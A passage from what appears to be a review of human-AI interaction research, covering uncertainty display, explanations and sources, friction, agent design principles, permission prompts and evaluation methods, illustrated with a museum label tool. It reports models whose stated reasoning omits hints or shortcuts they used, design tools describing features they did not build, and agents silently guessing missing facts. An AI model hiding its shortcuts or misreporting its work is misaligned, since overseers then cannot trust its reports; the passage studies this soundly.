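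This is good evidence that highlights work better when they point to likely corrections, but the experiment favoured that approach. The highlights came from people who had already corrected the same code, which made them close to an answer key. A commercial tool would have to predict edits to code nobody had seen before. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training such a predictor on records of programmers' past edits. A museum could do the same with curators' corrections, though some of those corrections would reflect taste rather than mistakes.

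Even accurate highlights can make people stop looking too soon. In one task, deleting the single highlighted "0" was enough to pass all the tests, but the code still failed in a special case that the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine people who saw that highlight submitted the faulty code. The rate was similar without the highlight, but these three submitted sooner, after an average of 6.8 minutes compared with 7.5 with no highlights.

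Newer research makes fine-grained highlights look riskier. In the *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) experiment, marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often but no better at finding its errors. This may be because people assume unmarked text has been checked. Marking uncertainty about the relations stated in an answer led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches of their own. A single rating for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. The programmers in the Codex study disliked the idea of a single score because it wouldn't help them find the error.

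A label tool therefore shouldn't highlight words just because the model found them improbable. It could instead compare each name and date with the catalogue and mark those that don't match. The tool should also make clear that an unmarked sentence may still be wrong.

### Putting doubt into words

A chatbot can also express uncertainty in a sentence. Small changes in wording can have a large effect, as *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) shows by measuring how often people relied on an answer after different opening words:

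| Opening words | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I would say it's" | 52% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The figures come in steps of four points, which would fit about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to dismiss. An open admission of doubt made people ignore the answer almost completely.

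Ignoring a hedged answer is only helpful if the answer is probably wrong. If the label tool adds "I'm not sure" to dates that are right 70 per cent of the time, curators who ignore those dates will throw away many correct ones. The wording has to be *calibrated*, meaning that it matches how often the system is right. For example, about 70 per cent of the answers given with 70 per cent confidence should be correct. This is difficult when the model writes the hedge itself, because the hedge, like the probabilities in verbalized sampling, may not reflect any real estimate.

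AI wording that expresses doubt can improve people's answers. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included first-person expressions of doubt, people agreed with the engine less often and gave more correct answers.

A hedge at the start of a long answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. *U-Lens* (2026) is about helping people find the uncertain part of a long response, assess it and decide what to do about it. Explaining the doubt would help with all three. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes explaining a verdict, which connects the evidence to the answer, from explaining uncertainty, which connects the evidence to the doubt. For the jug, an explanation of uncertainty might be "The catalogue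 gives 1450, but the excavation report gives 1380." Unlike "I'm not sure", this shows the curator which two documents to compare.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked. An explanation should help people notice when an answer is wrong, but it can also persuade them that the wrong answer is right. To distinguish these effects, researchers have to measure reliance on right and wrong answers separately, because a feature that increases both hasn't helped people tell them apart.

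*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 US adults. Each person answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, with help from "Theta", a fictional language model. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants didn't know that Theta's answers were wrong half the time. Half of its answers came with a one-paragraph explanation, and half came with three links to sources. The researchers prepared the explanations with ChatGPT and found the sources with Perplexity, an AI search engine.

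The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta:

| What came with Theta's answer | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement with Theta by 11 points when it was right and by nearly 5 points when it was wrong. Sources raised agreement by about 6 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 10 when it was wrong. Sources therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, while explanations mostly made them agree more. When people saw only the answer, they accepted wrong answers more readily than right ones, probably because the researchers had picked questions whose true answers sound unlikely.

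Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link, so the sources didn't work mainly by getting everyone to check. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37 per cent of the time if they clicked a link for that question, compared with 24 per cent if they saw links but didn't click. Clicking also raised the average time on a question from 1.1 to 2.1 minutes. More careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not explain all of the difference in accuracy. Even after opening a source, people accepted 63 per cent of the wrong answers.

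Some people treated the mere presence of links as a sign of quality. Twenty-nine said they had rejected answers because there were no sources. Even when Theta was wrong, links raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. This is dangerous if the sources are bad. The experiment's sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they support a claim only weakly. A label tool should link to the exact line in the catalogue, so that checking takes seconds, and leave out the link if no record supports the claim.

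The best design depends on how often the system is right. If it is right with probability *a*, the figures above imply that people who see only sources will answer correctly 73.4*a* + 31.8(1 − *a*) per cent of the time, and people who see both sources and explanations will do so 79.9*a* + 23.1(1 − *a*) per cent of the time. Sources alone do better only if *a* is below about 57 per cent. At 90 per cent, people would answer correctly about 69 per cent of the time with sources alone and 74 per cent with both.

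Someone who accepted every answer from that system would score 90 per cent. The calculation assumes that people behave as they did with Theta, whereas regular users of a more accurate system would probably learn to trust it more. Still, the calculation shows that a design can fail by making people reject too many good answers. As models improve, preventing this becomes more important for average accuracy, though a rare wrong answer can still do serious harm.

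People also noticed when an explanation contradicted itself. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did this by accident. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. People agreed with 69.7 per cent of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3 per cent of those with consistent ones.

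This result is less certain than the one for sources because it rests on three questions, which may have differed in other ways. No explanation of a right answer contradicted itself, so Kim and colleagues couldn't test whether contradictions also make people reject good answers. A model that writes better could make wrong answers harder to spot by giving consistent explanations for them. Software could point out contradictions, or compare several outputs and show where they conflict.

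### Whether displayed reasoning describes what the system did

An explanation can be a good argument for an answer without describing how the model reached it. The paragraph about Brazil's population is an example, and people can check its argument regardless of what happened inside the model. Problems arise when users mistake such an explanation for a record of how the model reached its answer.

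Liao and Vaughan give an example from an early version of GPT-4. Asked to translate "The doctor is here" into Portuguese, it used the masculine noun. It explained that Portuguese normally defaults to the masculine, but listed "teacher" among the professions whose default is feminine. In a new session, it translated "The teacher is here" with a masculine noun and explained that the default for "teacher" is masculine. Each explanation sounds reasonable, but they can't both describe a rule the model consistently followed.

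Many systems now also display written reasoning before the answer. This text can help a user follow an argument or notice a false assumption, but it can leave out what influenced the answer. *Design Theater* (Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Turpin and colleagues, who added misleading hints to prompts and found that models changed their answers without mentioning the hints. Google reported in October 2026 that a model more often took shortcuts without mentioning them after a training run accidentally penalised it for shortcuts in its written reasoning.

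Users can check whether a tool's stated plan matches the finished product, even though they can't look inside the model to check its reasoning. Imteyaz and colleagues made this comparison for tools that create app and web interfaces from a written request. These tools often state their design decisions, such as using a three-column layout or making tabs work from the keyboard. The researchers use the term "design theater" for design reasoning that sounds professional but has little to do with the interface.

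ChatGPT, Claude, Firebase Studio, Vercel v0 and Bolt were each given the same 24 tasks and produced 120 interfaces in total. Two people compared each specific promise a tool made with the interface it produced. A promise scored 1 if the tool kept it, 0.5 if it partly kept it and 0 if it didn't. Vague promises such as "user-friendly" didn't count.

The average score was 0.75. It was 0.79 for tasks about structure and 0.81 for styling, but only 0.66 for functions such as booking a table or recovering from an error. Claude had the highest overall score, at 0.87, and Firebase Studio the lowest, at 0.53.

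Imteyaz and colleagues summarise this as roughly a quarter of the design reasoning missing from the interfaces. The score doesn't support a claim that strong, because a partly kept promise loses half a point. A tool could score 0.75 by breaking a quarter of its promises and keeping the rest, or by keeping half in full and half in part. The score also depends on which features are promised, so a tool can score well if its description covers only simple features.

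A separate measure covered needs that the request implied but didn't state. Each task involved two established design principles, such as preventing errors or letting users undo an action. On functional tasks, four of the five tools followed 6 per cent or fewer of these principles. The tools had to work without the ready-made components that some of them normally use, which may have lowered their scores. This restriction is less likely to explain the broken promises, since the tools generated those promises themselves while working under it.

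The study didn't include users, so it can't show how often the descriptions mislead people. But the pattern is worrying because the weakest area is also the hardest to inspect. Anyone can see that a page has two columns instead of three, but people will only discover that the tabs don't work from the keyboard if they think to try them, and a manager who has just read that the tabs do work may not bother.

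Designers can avoid much of this problem by having software test the model's claims about its output. An interface generator could check the tabs before describing them as accessible. The label tool could count the words in a draft instead of relying on the model's claim that there are sixty. Where no test exists, the tool should present its reasoning as a plan, so users know they still have to check the result.

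### Friction and overreliance

Better information doesn't help people who never look at it. Designers can add friction to make them think before they accept an output. Much of the research on this goes back to Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), who tested *cognitive forcing functions* in *To Trust or to Think*. The 199 participants had to replace the main source of carbohydrate in a meal with a healthier ingredient of similar flavour, with suggestions from a simulated AI system. There were three kinds of friction:

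- People made their own choice before they saw the AI's suggestion.
- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.
- They saw the suggestion only if they asked for it.

These steps reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was greater for people who generally enjoy demanding mental work. These steps may therefore be least helpful to the users most inclined to accept whatever they see.

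The suggestions in that study came from a simple recommendation system. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested three ways of reducing overreliance on language models with 400 people. The tasks were to answer logic questions from a law-school entrance test and to estimate numbers from pictures. Everyone answered alone first and could change their answer after seeing the model's advice. One group saw a warning not to rely too much on the advice, and another saw the uncertain parts highlighted. A third group saw reasoning without a stated answer and had to work out the conclusion themselves.

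People accepted less wrong advice with these measures, but they generally didn't get better at judging when to rely on the model. For example, a curator who rejects every date the model suggests, including the correct ones, will also avoid accepting wrong dates. Studies that report only overreliance can therefore make friction look more useful than it is.

Friction can also give people something specific to think about. In *"It makes you think"*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) showed people short critiques of an AI system's suggestions, along with alternatives, as they drew up shortlists. They found, in a study of 24 people, that these "provocations" could prompt critical thinking. Participants' reactions depended on factors such as the task's urgency and importance, and whether they could act on the critique. The study is too small to show whether provocations generally improve decisions.

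The extra effort may help people who are learning. Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested seven ways of making novice programmers engage with AI-generated code with 82 people, then refined the best ones and tested those with 42. The most effective method asked learners what the program should do at each step before showing them the code for that step. Experienced programmers working to a deadline would probably turn this feature off.

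The time spent on checks adds up quickly. If the label tool asks a curator to confirm three dates in each of 200 labels and each date takes 20 seconds to check, the checks will take 3 hours and 20 minutes. That is reasonable if wrong dates are common or expensive to correct after printing. If nearly all the dates are right, the curator may start clicking "confirm" without reading, and the checks will then delay the work without catching the remaining errors.

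Friction is therefore easier to justify for a few consequential decisions than for every output. The label tool could ask for confirmation only when a date differs from the catalogue or the draft makes a claim about looting. It could also ask the curator to type the date from the record, which is harder to do without looking than pressing a button. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes that the value of explanations depends partly on the effort they take to use, so making a check easier may help as much as making acceptance harder.

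### What workers report about critical thinking

Experiments like these last only minutes, and people may behave differently when they use AI at work every day. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at least once a week. The workers described 936 tasks they had done with it and how much critical thinking each involved.

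People who had more confidence in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while those who had more confidence in their own ability reported more. The workers also said they put less effort into gathering information and solving problems, and more into checking the information and fitting the AI's answer to the problem.

The survey measured people's own recollections and judgements of their effort, not their ability to think, although it is often taken as evidence that AI weakens that ability. People who accept an answer without much thought may not realise it. The link between confidence and effort is also a correlation. Workers may trust AI most with easy tasks, which need less thought anyway, and spending little effort on a routine email can be sensible. To show that reliance is harmful, researchers would have to check whether people missed errors or did worse later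 without the AI.

The result is still a useful warning for designers, because the users who most need to check an output may be those who are confident in the AI and know little about the subject. A new museum assistant who is impressed by the label tool may see no reason to open the catalogue, so a design that shows sources only when users ask could fail to help the people who need them most.

### Labels for AI-made content

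A notice that AI made something shows its origin, but it doesn't make the output legible in the sense used here. A visitor who reads "written with AI" still can't tell whether the date is right. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, is mainly about this kind of disclosure. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must add marks that software can detect to generated text, images, audio and video. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market more time to comply with the marking rule. Organisations must disclose any deepfakes they publish. They must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A museum whose curator properly checks each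 label might therefore not need to mention the AI, but the curator would still need sources and warnings to check the labels.

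## Design principles for AI agents

A tool that drafts museum labels leaves every later step to the curator. An AI agent could also take those steps, such as searching the loan records, emailing a lender about a disputed date, updating the museum's website and sending the labels to the printer. The curator would then have to oversee what the agent does as well as judge what it writes.

### What changes when a system acts

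An agent's user may need to review its plan, its actions and the finished artifact. An agent could write a perfect museum label and still have sent the lender's confidential valuation to the printer, which checking the label alone wouldn't reveal. Some errors also take effect before anyone sees them, and a curator can't take back a sent email the way they can delete a wrong date from a draft.

Errors accumulate as well. Zhou, Roy and colleagues point out in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) that if an agent has a 90 per cent chance of getting each step right, it will get all ten steps of a task right only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). Agents have since become more reliable, but they also take on longer tasks. At 99 per cent per step, an agent will get ten steps all right 90 per cent of the time, but a hundred steps only 37 per cent of the time. The calculation is pessimistic because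 it assumes that the agent never repairs its own mistakes.

Many agents also keep memory between sessions. If a curator once accepts "about 1450" to save time and the agent stores this as a preference, it could put vague dates in labels for months.

### Fourteen principles in four stages

Horvitz's principles and the 2019 guidelines from Amershi and colleagues dealt mostly with single suggestions. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, propose 14 principles for longer collaborations:

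| Stage | Principle | What designers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Initially | Set accurate expectations | Tell users the agent's purpose, abilities and limits before they start |
| | Calibrate anthropomorphism | Make the agent only as human-like as suits the task |
| | Establish clear relational framing | Make clear whether it is, for example, an assistant or a companion |
| During interaction | Negotiate shared control | Vary autonomy with the risk and phase of the task, and let users override the agent |
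| | Make intent transparent | Show reasoning and intentions in as much detail as the user needs |
| | Use appropriate social cues | Use cues such as warmth without inviting too much trust |
| | Manage proactive initiative | Have the agent respond by default, and avoid interruptions that aren't urgent |
| Over time | Adapt to the user's state | Track how preferences and trust change as people use the agent |
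| | Capture goals and values in memory | Store what users want to achieve, not just what they did |
| | Actively prevent unhealthy dependency | Remove features that encourage dependence, and protect users' skills and autonomy |
| | Maintain behavioural consistency | Prefer predictable errors to random ones, without making the agent rigid |
| When things go wrong | Support shared repair | Let the user and the agent both help to clear up a misunderstanding |
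| | Tailor recovery to the failure | Give priority to the most costly errors |
| | Combine cognitive and affective repair | Explain what went wrong and acknowledge the mistake |

The team searched the ACM Digital Library, a database of computing research, for papers published since 2019 with "human-agent", or both "agent" and "design", in the title. The search returned 216 records, and 106 remained after the team removed papers that were off topic, were purely technical or had too little evidence. They coded each paper for features such as the type of agent, the design choices and the outcomes, and found 15 recurring themes. They dropped one theme because it concerned how designers work rather than how agents behave.

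The search terms brought in 14 papers on negotiation but would miss *Cocoa*, an important study of shared planning discussed below, because its title mentions agents but not design.

The amount of evidence also differs between principles. Shared repair comes mainly from one study by Foosherian and colleagues, which examined what should happen when a chatbot doesn't understand a phrase. Users liked it best when they and the system both learned from the failure, and least when they had to do all the adapting. The advice on apologies draws on work by Kox and colleagues, who found that an explanation with an expression of regret restored trust better than either alone.

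### What the IBM principles leave out

Several of the 14 principles closely resemble IBM's. Setting accurate expectations falls under IBM's "Design for mental models", shared control resembles co-creation, and IBM also advises designers to teach the system about its user. But Zhu and colleagues have no principle for helping people compare several outputs.

Dependency is the most important addition to IBM's principles. IBM's trust principle covers overreliance on wrong outputs, but people can also depend too much on an agent that is always right. For example, a curator may become unable to write a label without it, or a lonely person may stop seeing friends. Zhu and colleagues recommend removing flattery, exaggerated claims, unclear boundaries and language that encourages dependence. IBM's advice to test for user harms could cover dependency, but only if a team thought to test for it.

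It is hard to tell when dependence becomes unhealthy. People depend on any tool that saves them work, and many are content to forget how to do a tedious task. The principle is easiest to apply where the lost ability matters to the person or their job. The evidence for it is also thin. Zhu and colleagues cite a study in which people valued emotional connection with an agent but feared social withdrawal. This shows that users share the concern, but not how often the harm occurs.

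Shared repair also goes beyond the IBM principles. "Design for Imperfection" gives users ways to improve an output, whereas shared repair corrects the misunderstanding behind it. If an agent writes a label for children because it misread "family gallery", a curator could fix the label by hand and get the same mistake the next day. The agent should say how it understood the phrase, let the curator correct that interpretation and apply the correction to the remaining labels.

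The IBM principles also don't cover when an agent should interrupt, how predictably it should behave or how it should acknowledge a failure. These questions matter more when the software acts while the user is doing something else.

### Nine agents rated by the principles' authors

To show how the principles work in practice, three members of the team rated nine agents from −2 (violated) to +2 (followed). They spent about 90 minutes on each, first as a new user and then as a returning one, and left out principles that didn't apply. The paper highlights seven of the average scores:

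| Agent | Main use | Average |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | General | +1.14 |
| Claude Chat | General | +0.64 |
| Claude Code | Programming | +0.43 |
| Ash | Mental health | −0.20 |
| Pine AI | Personal finance | −0.25 |
| Consensus | Academic search | −0.31 |
| Character.ai | Companionship | −0.36 |

The other two agents were Manus, which carries out general tasks, and Claude Design. Across all nine agents, the most violated principle was preventing dependency (−1.22), followed by clear relational framing (−0.67). The agents did best on the principles for use during interaction and worst on those for use over time.

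These scores are early impressions from people with a stake in the result. The evaluators had written the principles, and they revised some of the wording after rating the agents. IBM, by contrast, recruited evaluators from outside the team. The published chart gives only one evaluator's rating for each agent and principle, so readers can't see how far the three agreed. Ninety minutes was also too short to see whether anyone became dependent, though the evaluators could identify features that might encourage dependency.

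Zhu and colleagues conclude that agents in emotionally sensitive and high-stakes settings follow the principles least. The gap between ChatGPT and Character.ai is large enough to take seriously. But Consensus, a search engine for research papers, scored lower than Ash, which offers emotional support, so emotional sensitivity can't explain the whole pattern. The difference between Consensus and Ash is tiny, though, and if all 14 principles apply, raising one rating by two points changes the average by 0.14.

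Another objection is that many of the source studies tested scripted or single-purpose agents from before language models. Zhu and colleagues reply that the principles reflect the relationship between a person and an agent, not the technology, and that more capable agents need them even more. Their argument is convincing for principles such as setting expectations and letting users take control, since people still need to know what they are delegating. It is weaker for findings that depend on particular kinds of error. For example, one study found that incoherent replies could make an agent more likeable because they amused people, but this is a poor guide to designing agents that can act for users, such as by sending emails.

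### Predictable conduct and varied content

Zhu and colleagues advise designers to put behavioural consistency ahead of accuracy. Taken literally, this conflicts with the view of IBM's researchers that generative variability is a core strength.

Studies by Daronnat and colleagues support making agents consistent. People working with an agent in real time could compensate for errors that followed a pattern, but they could not predict what the agent would do when its errors were random.

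Most of the conflict disappears if designers separate what an agent makes from how it behaves. The museum's agent could write three very different stories about a jug and still always save them in the same folder, ask before emailing a lender and stop when the curator presses "pause".

The separation doesn't help with random errors in the content. If the agent gets one date in thirty wrong, with no pattern, the curator has to check all thirty, however well the agent behaves otherwise. Variation in quality is therefore still a drawback, even when users welcome varied ideas.

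A plan can also be both content and conduct. Variety is useful while a curator is choosing between three ways of researching the jug. Once the curator has chosen one, the agent should follow it or ask before departing from it.

A language model chooses its next action by the same process it uses to write a story, so it may occasionally fail to follow an instruction such as "always ask before emailing". Designers can make the agent more reliable by putting the rule in ordinary software that blocks the email until the curator approves it.

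Consistency also has to allow for change, because two other principles are to adapt to the user and to vary autonomy. For example, an agent might stop asking about small edits after a month. This need not confuse anyone if the curator chose the change or the agent announced it. If either condition is met, consistency and adaptation are compatible for most of what an agent does.

### Cocoa: sharing the steps of a plan

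*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu et al., 2024) adds shared control to a document editor for scientists. A researcher highlights a question in their notes, and the agent offers several plans for answering it. The chosen plan becomes an editable list of steps, each assigned to the agent or the researcher.

A plan might have the agent list relevant topics, the researcher pick a few key papers and the agent find similar ones. The researcher can run the whole plan at once or one step at a time, and the agent pauses when it reaches a step assigned to the researcher. The researcher can also correct a step's output, for example by removing irrelevant papers, before later steps use it. If the researcher rewrites a step and the later steps no longer make sense, the software proposes new ones.

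Sixteen researchers used Cocoa for one task from their own projects and an ordinary chat for another. Both systems used the same model and search tools. On a five-point scale, the median rating for how easily they could steer the system was 4 for Cocoa and 3 for the chat, and nobody rated Cocoa lower. Ratings for ease of use and usefulness did not differ significantly. In Cocoa, people spent 34 per cent of the session reading outputs and 15 per cent correcting them, compared with 54 per cent and 3 per cent in the chat.

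The study is good evidence that editable steps help people direct an agent. It doesn't show that the steps led to better research, because nobody judged the results. A chat with an editable plan might have worked as well, but Feng and colleagues didn't test one.

In a lab study of Cocoa, most participants gave every step to the agent, partly because they were curious about what it could do. Seven of them then used Cocoa on their own projects for a week and kept more steps for themselves, such as developing arguments, reading closely and making strategic decisions. One often kept the last step because it concerned the project's main innovation. A single session may be a poor measure of how much people want to delegate.

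### Magentic-UI: approving actions and taking over

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files. The agent asks about anything unclear in the request, then shows a plan, which the user can edit and must accept. During the task, the user can take over the browser, for example to choose a different seat on a shuttle bus, and then hand it back. Users can save and reuse a successful plan, so they can inspect what the agent remembers.

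Before each action, the software checks a label set by the developers. It asks for the user's approval if the action is labelled always irreversible, such as uploading a file, and proceeds without asking if the action is labelled never irreversible, such as scrolling. For actions that might be irreversible, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask, so only the first two rules are fully predictable.

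In a test with 162 questions, a second language model simulated a user who knew how to solve each one. This raised the share of correct answers from 30 to 52 per cent, although the agent asked for help on only 10 per cent of questions. The result overstates the benefit of occasional advice, because the simulated user also supplied the final answer to 18 per cent of questions.

Twelve people then tried the system on three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, listing tuna recipes and comparing ticket prices for an aquarium. Many edited the plan to add their own preferences. Some wanted to approve payments, but six thought approval was unnecessary for adding an item to a shopping cart. Four asked for a third option in approval requests, because "yes" and "no" gave them no way to suggest something else. Only 42 per cent said they would like to use the system often.

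These controls help only if users notice that something is wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same sessions and found that ten of the 12 finished attempts at the aquarium task gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find a child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three of those users noticed.

The team then tested different summaries of the agent's work with 12 people, most from the first study. People recognised wrong answers 39 per cent of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65 per cent of the time with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the comparison is rough. People who missed an error often said that the process had looked reasonable.

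In a third study, also with 12 people, an interface based on requirements and assumptions helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than with the original display. For the museum's agent, a list of assumptions such as "used the catalogue date because the loan record has none" is probably worth including, but a tidy account of the agent's work could make a curator too willing to approve that work.

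### The case against frequent approval

One Magentic-UI user said that "watching what it's doing the whole time" defeats the purpose of an agent. An agent saves the user no time if approving 30 steps takes as long as doing them.

Asking users for frequent approval may also fail to protect anyone. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its programming agent approve 97 per cent of requests for permission. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in which one request was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

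Anthropic published these results to support replacing most requests with an automated check. The testers also weren't risking their own files, and people might be more careful when they are. But the artificial setting alone would not easily explain why attention fell over a session.

Users also get tired of being asked for permission. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and people's files. User review played a part in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking. Another problem was that the requests showed a command but not its effect. "Run setup.py" looks routine, but the file could contain any instructions.

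Even an attentive user may not have enough information to decide whether to approve an agent's action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) explains that what makes an action harmful may lie outside the action. For example, a curator might reasonably let the agent read a confidential loan file and later let it email a summary to the printer. Neither request would show that the two actions together could disclose confidential information.

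Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared approval of each action, automated review and rules that users wrote in advance. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 113 participants' own rules blocked fewer actions that went too far than either alternative did. People had explicitly approved most of those actions when the agent asked.

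### Matching approval to the stakes

Zhu and colleagues reply that an agent's autonomy should depend on context. On this view, an agent is more useful in ambiguous or high-stakes work if it can hand over control or ask for confirmation.

Designers can adapt Horvitz's method for weighing interruptions. Asking the user is worthwhile if the chance of an error, multiplied by the chance that the user will catch it and by the harm it would cause, exceeds the harm of interrupting. Suppose a wrong email to a lender would do a museum 1,000 times as much harm as an interruption. Asking is then worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 0.1 per cent if the curator catches every error, but only when it is above about 0.7 per cent if the curator catches 13.6 per cent of them. Needless requests also make people less attentive to important ones, so asking less often can make an agent safer.

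When mistakes can be repaired, a check is useful mainly for the time it saves. Zhou and colleagues built a model that calculates when to check from the agent's error rate and the time needed to confirm work, find mistakes and redo steps. If an agent makes a mistake in step 2 of a ten-step task and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo nine steps. Checking after step 5 reduces that to four.

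Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people supervising simulated agents. Tasks took 13.5 per cent less time with checks along the way than with a single check at the end, and 81 per cent of participants preferred the checks along the way. Nearly all the benefit came from tasks where the agent made a mistake early, which took about 29 per cent less time. When the mistake came late, the extra checks made the task slightly longer. The model accounts only for time, so the researchers suggest that high-stakes actions may need a compulsory check however reliable the agent is.

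Approving a plan may be a better use of users' attention than approving each command. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual requests. This suggests that people have opinions about plans that they don't have about commands. It doesn't prove that they review plans more carefully, because a plan gives them more to disagree with.

Experienced users of Claude Code have partly replaced approving its actions in advance with stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes Anthropic data in which new users let Claude Code run without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, at about 9 per cent of work steps instead of 5. Stepping in later is reasonable when the agent is writing a draft, but it is too late if the agent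 has already deleted an archive.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the commercial agents it examined often made users choose between constant permission requests and an automated reviewer they could barely control. Willison agrees that automation is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that Anthropic's automated check still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands.

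Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they decide whether to approve an agent's actions. Participants considered an action's risk, whether it fitted the task and where the agent was running. The researchers recommend showing clearly whether an action can be undone, and letting users reject an approach as well as a single action. They also warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only mean the user is tired. For example, an agent that treated 50 quick approvals as permission to email lenders would be learning from the curator's least careful decisions.

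Designers also can't rely entirely on users' first impressions to judge the stakes of a task. In Zhou and colleagues' study, many people thought online shopping was too trivial to need checks, although the agent often got it wrong. The museum could sensibly start by letting the agent search records and draft labels freely, while requiring the curator to approve the research plan and every email, website change and print order. Each request should show the recipient, the full text and any confidential source the agent used, so that the curator can see what they are approving.

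## How the principles are tested, and whether results carry from one field to another

A museum deciding whether its AI agent should ask permission before sending each email could consult a list of principles, a survey, an experiment or its own records, which are different kinds of evidence. Designers can find a principle clear and useful even if it makes no difference to curators, and a feature that helps programmers may only slow curators down.

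### Four kinds of test

| Test | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert inspection | Evaluators compare products with a list of principles | Whether the principles are clear and relevant, and where a product departs from them | Whether the departures trouble users |
| Design workshop | A team applies the principles to its own product | Whether they lead to ideas | Whether the ideas work |
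| Controlled comparison | People do similar tasks with and without a feature | Whether the feature changes what people do, feel or make | Whether the effect lasts or holds elsewhere |
| Study in normal use | People use a product for their own work over days or months | How they fit it into their work, and what goes wrong | What caused any change |

Weisz and colleagues tested the IBM principles with inspections and workshops, and Zhu and colleagues inspected nine agents. The participants in such tests are designers and researchers, so the results show whether designers can use a principle but not how it affects users.

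An evaluator who inspects a product also assumes that the principles are correct. If a list required every tool to show three drafts, an evaluator would mark down a label-writing tool that shows one good draft, even if curators preferred it. The IBM evaluation looked for faults in the principles themselves. That method can reveal unclear wording and missing advice, but not whether the advice helps.

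*A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (2020) compared guidelines from Microsoft, Google and Apple, and found that only Microsoft explained how it had developed and evaluated its own.

*Human-AI Interaction for Diverse Humans* (Anderson, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes 16 controlled experiments, with about 1,000 participants in total, that tested Microsoft's guidelines on AI features in software such as PowerPoint. In almost all of the experiments, participants preferred products that followed a guideline to products that broke it. The experiments measured participants' preferences and experience, not the quality of their work, but similar experiments on the IBM principles would still be useful.

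Averages can also hide differences between users. Anderson and colleagues divided the participants by five traits, such as attitude to risk and whether they learn by tinkering, and found 112 patterns that did not show in the averages. Some of these may be due to chance, because the data allow so many comparisons.

Field studies rarely capture completely normal use. In *Unlocking Scientific Concepts* (2025), teachers spent a week using a tool that generates analogies for science lessons. They decided when to use it and for which lessons, but the researchers encouraged them to use it often, so how much they used it is weak evidence of whether they would have adopted it. *What Users Think of Generative AI* draws on app-store reviews, which come from people using products for their own purposes. But people who write reviews aren't typical users, and they often can't tell which design decision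 caused a problem.

*Dimensions of Generative AI Evaluation Design* (Dow, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists seven choices behind any evaluation: the setting, the type of task, the source of the inputs, the style of interaction, the duration, what to measure and how to score it. Two experiments on co-creation could differ in all seven, which is one reason their results may disagree.

### Inspection by a language model

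Inspection is already cheap, and it would be cheaper if a language model could do it. Two studies published in 2025 that compared language models with human experts reached nearly opposite results.

Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh (2025), in *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation*, gave GPT-4 screenshots of a home-rental app and a language-learning app, and had it look for violations of Nielsen's ten heuristics. Ten freelance experts, five for each app, inspected the same screenshots:

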